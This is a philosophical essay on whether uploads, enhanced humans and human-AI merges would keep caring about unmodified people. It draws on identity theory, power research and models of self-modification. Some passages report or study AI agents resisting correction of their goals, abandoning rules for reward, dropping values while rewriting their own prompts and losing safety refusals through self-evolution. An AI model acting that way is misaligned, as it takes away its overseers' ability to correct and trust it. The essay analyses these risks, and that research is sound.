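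Many philosophers share the woman's fear. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 54% of those who answered said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28% said that the person would survive. Yet 44% favored a psychological view of identity, compared with 19% for a biological one. Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival. The teletransporter would produce a living brain, so doubts that a computer can be conscious may explain some of the extra pessimism about uploading.

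### Does it matter whether it is you?

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that we care too much about this question. In his version of the teletransporter, one machine scans and destroys a traveller on Earth, and another builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people would be afraid to use it because the replica might not be them. Parfit replies that there is no deep further fact to worry about. Once we know that the replica will have the traveller's memories, intentions and loves, and a body made of new matter, we know everything that will happen, and whether to call the replica "me" is a choice of words. What matters is the psychological connection, whatever its cause. It might be reasonable to mildly prefer keeping one's old brain, as people prefer their own wedding ring to an identical one, but Parfit thinks that great fear "cannot be rational".

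He applies this even to a traveller in Jake's position. The scanner leaves the traveller alive, but with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. In a passage that *Persons in Prospect* quotes, the replica promises by video link to love the man's wife, care for his children and finish his book, but this doesn't comfort the dying man. Parfit still maintains that the man's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival. He compares the man to someone who takes a sleeping pill that erases all memory of the half hour before sleep. Nobody will remember what the person thought during that half hour, but we don't usually regard its end as a death.

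Parfit found his conclusion liberating and said that he cared less about his own death. But he conceded that someone could conclude instead that, if ordinary survival involves no deep further fact either, we have no special reason to care about our own futures. He knew of no argument that refuted this. Chalmers thinks there could be a further fact about survival. If there is, the woman might know everything about the procedure and still not know whether she would wake up.

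Even if Parfit is right, she still has much to fear from uploading. The replica in his example has a normal living brain, so his argument does not show that an upload would be conscious. The scan might also miss some of her memories or much of her character.

She could lose as much through gradual enhancement. Suppose a programme of improvements replaces a random 1% of her memories, tastes and convictions each month. Each month she is nearly the same as the month before, and Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives changes of this kind. But after 100 months only about 37% of what she started with would remain, and after 500 months less than 1%. Parfit holds that direct psychological connections matter and come in degrees, so on his view she could reasonably care much less about the woman at the end of the programme than about herself next month.

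### Fearing your own later self

Parfit tells a story about someone who fears this kind of change. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and of her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent, and she feels that agreeing would betray the man she married.

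Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the young man is not entitled to give away the inheritance. If his older self is effectively another person, the inheritance belongs to that person, and Parfit himself doubts that people can bind their later selves. The older man also keeps many of his younger self's memories and traits, and so perhaps some right to release his wife from her promise. She will have changed over the years too, which weakens her obligation to keep it.

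These are good objections to the arrangement, but they don't address the young man's fear. He wants the peasants to have the land, and he has reason to think that the owner of the estates will one day want to keep it. The threat is equally real whether we call that owner the same man or a different one. The older man may be sane, free of anyone's influence and content with how he has turned out, but that wouldn't reassure the young man. It might help him to learn that he would change his mind for a good reason, such as discovering that the plan would leave the peasants hungry.

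He fears changes that ordinary ageing might bring over decades, but a person who could edit their own motives might change as much in an afternoon.

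## Does a human origin make successors trustworthy?

The woman's brother wants to know how her upload would treat him, whether or not it would really be her. The main reason for optimism is that it would start with her motives. It would presumably love him, dislike cruelty and feel guilty about breaking a promise, and no engineer would need to work out how to give it those feelings.

### The case for trust

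In general form, the argument goes like this:

1. Human motives are complicated, and nobody knows how to build them from nothing.
2. Enhanced humans and uploads start with human motives.
3. So they start with motives closer to our interests than a machine designed from scratch would have.
4. The closer a powerful being's motives start to our interests, the better it is likely to treat us.
5. So we have more reason to trust enhanced humans and uploads with power than designed machines.

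The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach augmentation. You start with someone who already has good motives and raise their intelligence, rather than designing the motives yourself. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher 2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates why designing motives is hard. Suppose engineers order a robot never to let a human come to harm through inaction. People come to harm all the time, so a powerful enough robot might put everyone into a coma to keep them safe. The engineers could add that comas count as harm, but the robot might then find some other horrible way to obey. An enhanced nurse with good motives could do the same job without being told that comas count as harm.

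The first step may be weaker than it looks. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, points out that a few people failing to write down human values in their spare time doesn't prove that a thousand researchers would fail in a decade. Engineers have also mostly stopped writing an AI's goals by hand. They now train systems on enormous amounts of human writing and on people's ratings of the answers, which gives the systems some information about human values. But a system can learn to write well about kindness without being kind, whereas we already know that most humans have some kindness.

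Augmentation would preserve bad motives as well as good ones. Danaher remarks that it might be wonderful to make Florence Nightingale superintelligent and a nightmare to do the same for Hitler.

### Humans want different things

Step 3 assumes that a being with human motives will care about other humans. But it might want for itself what other humans want for themselves, without wanting it for them too. For example, a man who fights to get his children the last two places in a lifeboat has a human motive, but he is acting at the expense of other people's children.

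*3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of uploads, calls the assumption that a human origin makes successors trustworthy "flat out, dangerously false". Stalin pursued human desires, with terrible results for the people he ruled. People need locks because humans don't reliably serve one another's interests, and an uploaded burglar would still be willing to steal. The essay also rejects the hope that a tyrannical upload would be satisfied with a simulated palace and simulated servants, which would take very few resources to provide. Tyrants also want security, admiration and obedience from real people, and they rarely give up power once they live in luxury.

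The sister's upload would start out loving her brother, so he has a reason to trust it that doesn't apply to the upload of a stranger who loves other people.

Still, most people aren't tyrants. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, an online discussion of how far humans share values, one participant points out that we don't see population growth as a disaster, even though every new person's aims differ from ours. This participant thinks people are mostly selfish but get along because they gain from trade and from obeying laws, as a baker sells bread to earn a living. Another replies that people also value each other's welfare for its own sake, and that society depends on this. The second participant guesses that about 1% of people treat others purely transactionally, and that life would be appalling if 90% did.

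Both may be partly right, but the difference matters a great deal to the brother. A baker who sells bread only because he needs customers has no reason to feed anyone once he can do without them. Likewise, an upload that could get everything it wanted from other uploads would not need the brother. He would then be safe only if the upload cared about him for his own sake, or if somebody else could make it behave.

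Some people are callous, so an uploaded human could be callous too. If 1% of people are callous and a company uploads a hundred people at random, the chance that at least one is callous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Screening might lower that figure, but volunteers might be worse than a random sample, since Laakasuo found that manipulative people are more likely to approve of uploading. The harm one callous upload could do would depend on whether the other ninety-nine could restrain it.

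### What power does to people

Someone who has always behaved decently may have done so partly because the people around them could complain, leave or hit back. If successors become much more powerful than everyone else, that restraint will disappear. Psychologists have studied what happens when people gain power on a much smaller scale.

The largest review is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) led by Tyler Sabey. It covers 813 samples with 269,534 participants and tests a 2003 theory that power makes people feel better, pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. The results support the theory and suggest that power changes behaviour mostly by changing how people feel. Acting with less restraint can be kind or unkind, since a powerful man might leave a waiter an enormous tip or shout at him.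 *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes the finding as power amplifying whatever traits leaders already have.

Many experiments on power only ask people to imagine having it or to remember a time when they did. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues criticise this method in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, and instead gave participants real power over real money. Appointed leaders decided how much they and their followers would be paid. Leaders could increase their own pay, but every 5 units they gained cost their followers 6, so the group as a whole lost. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders made more of these harmful choices when they had more followers, and when they had more options to choose from.

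In the second study, which had 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions. They knew what the participants thought a responsible leader should do. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them. The most corrupt leaders had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's choice with a formula. Let *x* be how much the leader takes, *n* the most that other people would accept, and *l* the leader's gain from each unit. The leader's satisfaction is

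*L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0),

where *L* is the money the leader starts with and *c*(*p*) is the discomfort of exceeding the norm by one unit. They assume that this discomfort falls as the leader's power, *p*, grows. Up to *n*, taking more causes no discomfort at all. Beyond *n*, the leader takes more only if *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). According to this model, a leader with a strong conscience could behave perfectly for years until growing power pushed *c*(*p*) below *l*, and then take everything available. Real people are surely less abrupt. But if the model is even roughly right, a woman's good behaviour before she becomes powerful is limited evidence about her behaviour afterwards.

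Some of the effect in these games may come from opportunity rather than a weaker conscience, since a leader with more options has more ways to take money, but the followers lose money either way.

Other evidence is less alarming. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that a temporary sense of power made no clear difference on average to how helpful, generous or cooperative people were. In the 29 results from experiments that put people in positions of power, these behaviors were 0.10 standard deviations lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 lower to 0.15 higher. Published and unpublished studies had similar results.

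Zhu and colleagues found that power made people 0.75 standard deviations more helpful when others could see what they did, and perhaps 0.37 less helpful when nobody could. If that is right, powerful successors might treat unmodified people well only while someone whose opinion they valued was watching. But the figure for visible behaviour rests on ten results from four sources. Two of those sources list experiments with identical group sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same data twice. Their list of results also pairs several negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, which suggests some of the numbers are wrong.

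At least one effect reported in this field shrank when researchers tested it again. *When those who know do share* reports three experiments on whether power makes people keep important information to themselves. The correlation was 0.24 in the first experiment (127 people), 0.14 in the second (123) and 0.09 in the third (185). The second and third results were compatible with chance.

Ordinary amounts of power don't reliably make people unkind, although real control over other people's money can make them greedier. If power mainly amplifies people's existing tendencies, that would explain some of the conflict between studies. *Out of Control!?* cites an experiment in which people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when thinking of themselves as individuals than when thinking of their ties to others. On this view, a lot depends on who becomes powerful. But the honest leaders in Bendahan's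 games are a reason not to rely on character alone.

This is all weak evidence about extreme power. A participant who controls a stranger's pay still has to live among equals afterwards. An upload that thought a thousand times faster than anyone else, and could copy itself, would have no equals unless there were other uploads like it.

### When people pursue their values to the limit

Even a kind and incorruptible successor might want a future that the rest of us would hate. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) starts from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worth almost nothing. For example, a powerful AI that shared all our values except our wish to avoid boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

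One argument for fearing AI is that small differences in values become enormous when someone pursues those values as far as possible. Carlsmith asks why this should apply only to machines, since humans also differ from one another and the argument includes no threshold below which a difference is safe. For example, two people might give to the same charities and agree about almost everything today, though one wants as much happiness as possible and the other cares only about preventing suffering. If each could remake the universe, the first would fill it with happiness and the second might leave it empty.

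Carlsmith calls it a convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree about what matters if they thought about it for long enough, and says nobody has yet defended it. Some of his friends would happily spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect but unreal experiences, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that would destroy most of what matters.

This argument works only if two people's agreement breaks down in strange and extreme worlds, as it does for the two charitable donors. Imperfect agreement alone isn't enough. Suppose Ann's and Ben's ratings of possible worlds are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. A world ten standard deviations better than average for Ann will, on average, be nine better for Ben, so he should be delighted if she gets her way. Carlsmith accepts that we need to know much more about when and why agreement breaks down in extreme worlds.

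Carlsmith doesn't think other people are as dangerous as Yudkowsky's machines. Taken to its limit, the argument would mean that you could trust only yourself, and only at this moment, because falling in love or reading a book might change your values slightly. Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a decent future if they had the power to. But he points out that we have never had to rely on this. People with different values live together partly because laws, rivals and limited resources stop any of them from getting everything they want.

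The best lesson to take from the essay seems to be that the brother needs some successors to care about people like him, and those who do need enough power to protect him from the rest. They don't have to share his exact values, which his neighbours don't share either. Having many successors instead of one dictator would help only if some of them cared about people like him.

### Bloody baggage

The objections so far suggest that human successors could be dangerous, but not that they would be more dangerous than machines. In a talk on superhuman intelligence, Vinge (2005) credits a friend, Mike Gannis, with an argument that they might be. Evolution left humans with "millions of years of bloody baggage" in our brains, and engineers could design a machine without it. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge considered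 the argument valid, except for Gannis's trust in himself.

io9's *Why Cyborgs and Mutants are More Likely to Kill Us than Robots* gives a popular version. Enhanced people would still want land, water and nice houses, and would resent how we had treated them. They would also feel revulsion at what they used to be. The resentment is plausible, since people do take revenge. The revulsion is more doubtful. Someone who moves to a big city may look down on the town they came from, but they usually still visit their parents.

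Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that discredit them. For instance, we may favour our own group because ancestors who did so left more descendants, not because outsiders matter less. A successor who inherited that bias and came to see unmodified people as outsiders could treat them badly without feeling guilty.

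But evolution also gave us affection, guilt and a sense of fairness, which a machine may also lack. A machine with no hatred could still destroy a city to use the land. Gannis is in effect comparing humans with a machine that its designers have made gentle. If engineers could do that reliably, he would be right, and there would be little reason to put up with human jealousy and spite. They can't yet, so the case for trusting a human successor currently looks stronger, at least if that human is a typical person. But engineers may have decades more practice at making machines gentle before anyone can upload a human.

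The argument is also stronger for the worst people than for typical ones. An indifferent machine might kill the brother, but a cruel upload might keep him alive to hurt him.

### Which successors the arguments cover

The case for trust and Gannis's argument both apply fully to enhanced humans, who keep a living human brain with all its affection and aggression. Enhanced humans would also share many of our practical interests. For example, they would want to keep the oxygen in the atmosphere, because they would need it as much as unenhanced people do.

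An upload wouldn't need oxygen, so whether it protected the atmosphere would depend more on whether it cared about those who do. It would have human motives only if the copy were accurate. Brain injuries can change a person's character dramatically, and a flawed copy might keep a woman's intelligence but lose some of her sympathy. An accurate copy would keep her temper too, so Gannis's argument would still apply. The worries about power and about values pursued to the limit are more serious for uploads than for enhanced humans, because uploads could run faster and multiply. If most of the powerful uploads were copies of one person, they might also be less inclined than a mixed group to restrain each other.

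In a merged system, only the human part would start with human motives. The AI part might have been trained to be gentle, or it might have quite alien goals. A human origin would therefore be a reason for trust only if the human part had enough influence over what the whole system did. Gannis's argument also concerns the human part, which could bring an old grudge to a system able to act on it.

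## How could modification change what a successor wants?

Even if the woman's upload starts out loving her brother exactly as she did, he still needs to know whether it will love him after it has rebuilt parts of its own mind. A successor's human origin is evidence about its first motives, but weaker evidence about its later ones as the changes add up. An attempt to make someone more intelligent could alter what she wants, or how she acts on it, in at least four ways.

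### Side effects

Evolution adapted each part of the brain to work alongside the other parts as they are. If surgeons enlarged one region, it might send stronger signals, and the regions it competes with would have less influence on what the person notices, feels and does. Her motives could change even though nobody intended it.

Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, may be a natural example of how changing the brain's proportions can change social feelings. Children with it are extremely sociable, often talkative, and lack the usual wariness of strangers, but they struggle with many mental tasks. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes are not. One hypothesis is that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, dominate because the competing signals are weak. If so, an engineer who enlarged someone's frontal lobes to improve her planning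 might also change how she felt about other people.

Evolution gives another reason to expect side effects. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey of ways to raise intelligence, describes "Algernon's law", named after a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. According to the law, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have helped our ancestors leave more descendants. A simple drug that improves memory therefore probably has some drawback, though it may no longer matter. For example, a brain that needed more food would have been dangerous in a famine but would be a minor expense today. The law is a reason to look for hidden drawbacks, but it doesn't imply that they will affect a person's motives.

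The main reply is that living things are robust. A transplanted kidney works in a stranger's body, and many people regain abilities after a stroke as other parts of the brain take over. If doctors made one modest change and waited a few years before the next, the brain might adapt to each. People also already differ greatly in intelligence, and very clever people don't seem to want wildly different things from everyone else.

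This is a good reply for changes within the human range, such as choosing among embryos. It is weaker for larger changes, because organisms are robust mainly to problems their ancestors survived, and no ancestor had a frontal cortex twice the usual size. Even a person with an ordinary brain can become psychotic after a few nights without sleep. A brain might also adapt well enough to keep the person healthy and capable without preserving her old motives.

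### Ability without judgement

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay from January 2026, uses the example of a three-year-old to illustrate what might go wrong if people became more capable without becoming wiser. A child who suddenly gained an adult's strength could kill someone in a tantrum, but wouldn't do much damage if they also gained an adult's self-control. The essay collects possible objections to raising human intelligence, and its author, who favours raising it, doesn't accept all of them.

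Modification would probably improve intelligence more than wisdom, because researchers can most easily improve what they can measure. IQ tests are quick and fairly reliable, but nobody has a comparable test of wisdom. The first people to enhance themselves or their children might also be unusually reckless, since more cautious people would wait.

Greater ability doesn't by itself give anyone new aims, but someone who can edit her own mind needs judgement to do it safely. Suppose a woman's reasoning improves enormously while her ability to notice her own mistakes stays the same. She might find a brilliant argument for removing her jealousy and not notice that she was also removing her attachment to her friends. If she were also the cleverest person she knew, she might stop listening to anyone who warned her.

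Judgement may improve somewhat with intelligence, because a more intelligent person can foresee more of the consequences of her actions. It is unclear how much it improves, since many very intelligent people make terrible decisions about their own lives.

### Filling the gaps in an upload

An upload's motives could change before it had modified itself, because the engineers who built it from a scanned brain would have incomplete data. Researchers know something about what a neuron does within a second, but *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that very little is known about processes that take more than about five seconds, and thinking depends on those too.

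The engineers might fill the gaps with machine learning, letting a computer adjust the unknown parts of the model until it behaved like a human brain in tests. Many different settings could pass a short test, and nothing would steer the computer toward the one that matched the woman's brain. The upload might then talk just as she would for half a minute, because its fast processes were accurate, but learn from the conversation in a way that no human does. If she became a little more patient each time she saw she had hurt somebody, and the upload lacked whatever produced that change, it might seem just like her on the first day but after a year be noticeably colder than she would have been.

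An upload could also copy a person's reasoning very well but her values poorly. According to the same survey, the structures beneath the cortex have an especially large role in what people value, and they are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied.

Longer tests would help. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a person, engineers could watch a year of its life in about nine hours. But they would have to know how the woman herself would have changed over that year, and if the scan had destroyed her brain, they would have no one to compare the upload with.

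### Selecting copies for intelligence

The fourth mechanism requires no understanding of the brain. A company could make a thousand copies of an upload, alter each at random, give them all hard problems and keep the one that does best. It could then repeat the process with copies of the winner. The copies become more intelligent, but nobody checks whether they are still kind.

Suppose alterations that raise intelligence tend slightly to lower sympathy, with a correlation of −0.2. The most intelligent of a thousand altered copies will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and therefore about 0.65 below it in sympathy. Ten rounds with this effect would lower sympathy by about 6.5 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the spread produced by one round of alterations. With no correlation, sympathy would drift at random, and after ten rounds it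 would typically be about three standard deviations higher or lower than at the start.

The company could also test for sympathy, although a clever enough copy might work out what the testers hoped to see. The company could stop early, or leave long gaps between rounds so that each improved copy had time to find a safer method. A copy that was much more intelligent but otherwise only slightly changed might solve the problem.

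The people who used this method might be a bad sample, though. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so many of the copies would be confused or in distress. Anyone who agreed to do this to copies of herself would have to be unusually untroubled by it. (Competition between whole populations of successors could also select for certain motives, without any company choosing the winners.)

### Would a successor protect its own goals?

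A sensible successor would know about these dangers and try to avoid them. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any advanced AI would protect its goals from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, its future self would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so it would have a strong reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies to a woman who loves her brother and is considering a change that might make her indifferent to him.

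Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own goals, such as wanting to have no goals. It might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save space, if it expected never to need that part. Or it might gain from visibly changing its motives. For example, an agent might deter attackers by making itself vengeful, if it could prove the change. This last exception could easily apply to humans. An uploaded woman who feared being robbed might give herself a taste for revenge that she never had before she was uploaded.

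Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. They consider an agent that can rewrite itself however it likes and that rates a plan by

*u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …,

where each *u* measures how well things go at one moment, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later moments count for less. They compare three kinds of agent, which differ in how they apply this formula.

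- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goals it will have then. Its best plan is to adopt a goal that everything satisfies. A chess program of this kind that found a way to edit its own goals would give itself full marks forever and stop caring about chess.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes. It sees no difference between a harmless change and a disastrous one, so it may damage itself by accident.
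- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how its altered self would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that, if such an agent begins by choosing perfectly, every later version will serve the original goals as well as the first would have.

The possibility of self-modification is harmless to an agent's original goals only if the agent foresees how its changes will affect its behaviour and judges them by what it wants now. Such an agent would keep bad goals too, so a tyrant who modified himself this way would remain a tyrant.

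Humans often fall short of both conditions. Someone who mainly wants to feel content has a reason to make herself content with anything, including her brother's misery. A person who takes a memory drug without considering its other effects resembles the ignorant agent.

People also make imperfect choices, and this matters more than one might expect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that are slightly irrational. Some have slightly wrong goals, beliefs about the world or attitudes to time, but choose perfectly in the light of them. The harm those agents can do has a limit that doesn't grow over time. Others sometimes choose an option that is slightly worse than the best, by at most some amount *ε*. After *t* steps, those agents may in the worst case have lost

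*ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1)

of the value they could still have achieved, until there is nothing left to lose.

With *γ* = 0.9, the future can be worth at most 10. If *ε* = 0.01, the worst possible loss starts at a thousandth of that, grows to about a tenth by step 45, and reaches all of it by step 67. The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts the future, counting harm 66 steps away as less than a thousandth of the same harm today. A change that will eventually ruin everything can therefore look like a trivial mistake now. For a more patient agent with *γ* = 0.99, total loss takes more than 900 steps.

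Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that most such agents might do much better. They also assume that nobody outside can correct the agent. But both models are too optimistic about humans in one respect, because their agents get exactly the modification they choose. A woman who alters her brain may get something else, as the first three mechanisms suggest. She might want to protect her love for her brother and not know which changes would threaten it.

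### Experiments on AI agents

Nobody has watched a human rewrite her own motives, but researchers have watched AI systems do something similar. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a prompt, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, revised it or declared itself finished. Stroganov set no goal in a third of the runs, asked the model to make itself happier in another third, and asked it to make itself better in the rest.

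Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But at some point in 22 runs, the prompt dropped the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. Some of these omissions were just the result of shortening, as when one model cut its prompt from 269 words to eight and no longer mentioned helping anyone. The goal also made a difference, since 99% of prompts from the self-improvement runs mentioned the user, compared with only 31% from the happiness runs.

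The models also judged their own progress poorly. In one run, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times and called one new version a "remarkable evolution" when it had mostly swapped adjectives. Stroganov later had models compare answers produced under old and new prompts without being told which was which. GPT-4o showed no reliable preference in 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from the newer one in 3.

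The findings about values, though, concern only what the prompts said, whereas *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour. The researchers had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and save lessons from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the saved lessons, although nobody had tried to make it less careful. *SEABench* (2026) argues that such comparisons don't show which failures come from self-improvement rather than chance or something else. A fall of 45 percentage points is too large to be chance, but the extra text might have distracted the model regardless of its content.

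Another experiment suggests that an agent's starting values may matter less once it can revise them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), agents with different values differed in how well they programmed. When they could rewrite their values in every round, the differences in performance shrank to about a third of their original size. If humans were similar, we could infer less about a successor from its human origin the longer it had been editing itself. But the smaller differences in performance don't show that the agents' values became more alike, since agents that perform similarly can still want different things.

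These results apply only loosely to humans. Stroganov's models changed some text, while the network that processed and evaluated the text stayed the same. A person who edited her brain would also be changing what she uses to evaluate the edits, so the models' steadiness offers little reassurance. But an AI learns to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and that habit may be easier to remove than affection a person has felt since childhood. The models' misplaced confidence seems more likely to carry over, since people are also often sure that a change has improved them without having tested it.

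### Small steps

Suppose the woman's upload adjusts itself once a week, and each adjustment preserves 99% of its commitment to treating unmodified people well. After 100 adjustments, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of that commitment remains, as with the programme that replaced 1% of the woman's memories and tastes each month. To keep 90%, each adjustment would have to preserve about 99.9%. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than a person, it could get through the hundred weeks in about seventeen hours.

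The calculation assumes that every change pushes in the same direction. If each was equally likely to strengthen or weaken the commitment by 1%, the typical shift after 100 changes would be only about 10%. A large loss therefore usually needs steady pressure, which rewards or selection for intelligence could supply. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes AI agents that quickly abandoned their rules when breaking them earned higher rewards. An upload that found slow, unmodified people tiresome might feel a similar pressure every week.

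Each version of the upload could sincerely approve the next, because a 1% loss of commitment seems too small to worry about. Each version would also judge by a weaker standard than the one before. When the upload considered its fifty-first adjustment, it would have only about 60% of its original commitment and so less reason to object. The woman who agreed to the first adjustment might be horrified by the result of the hundredth, which she would have had no chance to reject.

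Comparing each new version with the original would be safer. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI systems that improve themselves, measures drift this way so that fluctuations from one cycle to the next don't hide a long-term trend. An upload could keep an unaltered copy of itself and give it a veto, much as Parfit's young Russian relied on his wife. The copy would have to understand what it was judging, which would become harder as the upload grew more intelligent. It might also veto good changes.

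### Drift and growth

Value drift is a change in what someone wants that their earlier selves would not have approved. Such a change can be an improvement. A young man who has grown up believing that slavery is natural would probably refuse a treatment that promised to make him an abolitionist. But if he later meets enslaved people, learns what they suffer and changes his mind, he has lost nothing worth keeping. If he had protected his original goals, he would have defended slavery all his life.

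Everitt and colleagues describe a realistic agent that resists its designers if they try to correct a mistaken goal. It also has a reason to stop learning if learning would change what it wants. An upload that protected its goals perfectly would be predictable, but it would also keep whatever moral mistakes the original person had made.

To tell growth from drift, we can ask whether the younger man would have approved if he had known what the older man knows, and he might well have. We can also ask whether the cause of the change had anything to do with its merits. He became an abolitionist because enslaved people really were suffering, whereas an implant that dulled his sympathy would have worked whether or not anyone deserved that sympathy.

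These tests are hard to apply to someone much more intelligent than oneself. If the upload told the brother that it used to care about him too much, and gave reasons he couldn't follow, he wouldn't know whether it had gained a moral insight or just lost some of its concern for him. Real moral growth could also be bad for him, since successors might correctly conclude that pigs matter far more than most people now think and close his farm.

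### Deep brain stimulation

Doctors already treat brains in ways that sometimes seem to change what people want. In deep brain stimulation, a device sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain, often to reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some patients have developed hypersexuality and others have become more apathetic. If the stimulation caused these changes, a treatment meant to improve movement unintentionally altered patients' motives.

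Researchers disagree about whether deep brain stimulation changes personality. Gilbert and colleagues questioned how much evidence ethicists had when they discussed such changes. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues accept part of this criticism in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), but argue that the trials Gilbert's group called for might not settle the question, partly because averages can hide changes in individuals. If five patients in a hundred became more impulsive and five became less so, the average might not change.

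The evidence is thin. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note a lack of randomised trials, which matters because Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also affect behaviour. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review of work on the ethics of such treatments, found 77 publications. Of these, 65 were opinion pieces or reviews, 10 were interview studies and only 2 contained quantitative data.

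Part of the dispute is about what "personality" means. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, another review from 2025, says that scholars have no single accepted definition. *Becoming more oneself?* discusses one so broad that it includes the processes that control movement. Under that definition, curing a tremor changes a patient's personality. The brother can ignore this part of the dispute, because he wants to know whether people come to want different things and treat others differently.

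Some patients hope that treatment will change them. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts and may spend hours a day on rituals such as washing their hands. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that changes which would be unwelcome side effects in someone with a movement disorder may be part of recovery for these patients, who become freer to act on their own needs and desires. A woman who has long wished to stop washing her hands approves of the change in advance, while a man who becomes hypersexual after an operation for his tremor never agreed to that change.

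These studies make it more plausible that changing a brain for one purpose can also alter a person's motives. They don't suggest that deep brain stimulation makes people hostile, and it doesn't make them superhuman. If a patient's motives change, doctors can usually adjust the device or turn it off. If an upload modified itself, it might be the only one able to reverse the change, and it might no longer want to.

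## In a merged system, which part decides?

Suppose the woman keeps her brain and joins an AI to it instead of uploading. Schneider doubts that anyone would survive such a change, but that is a separate question. The woman's motives might stay the same, but her brother would be dealing with the whole system, and he would need to know how much her motives affected what it did. Advocates of merging expect the AI to become so much a part of her that it could no more turn against her than she could turn against herself.

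### The argument for merging

*Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which Tim Urban published on Wait But Why in 2017 after interviewing Musk, gives the fullest version of the argument. Musk starts from how slowly people communicate with machines. Someone using a phone types with two thumbs, and an AI that thought far faster would have little reason to wait for her. Musk expects such an AI to act independently of us, and thinks that the more separate it is from us, the more likely it is to turn on us.

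A very fast link to the brain would supposedly make the AI part of the person. The cortex, which does most of our reasoning, already works with the limbic system, a group of deeper structures involved in hunger, fear and desire. Musk wants the AI to relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. People feel hunger as their own, even though the limbic system helps produce it. Similarly, someone whose AI solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves.

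Musk thinks the alternative to merging is to be left behind like a house cat, and that even this would be a good outcome. He also hopes that billions of people would have their own AI extensions, so that no single tyrant or machine could dominate. But that is an argument for spreading power widely, and people could also defend themselves with AIs they used as ordinary tools. The advantage merging is supposed to have over such tools is that the AI would be loyal.

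Urban was not entirely convinced. He writes that the idea of being an AI made sense to him one night but no longer did the next day, when he tried to explain it to a friend. He also asked Musk whether a fast link would be enough, given that computers think so much faster than people. Musk replied that it wouldn't solve every problem but was "directionally correct". He guessed that healthy people could be using such a device in eight to ten years, but nearly ten years later, implants are still medical devices.

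### What a faster link would carry

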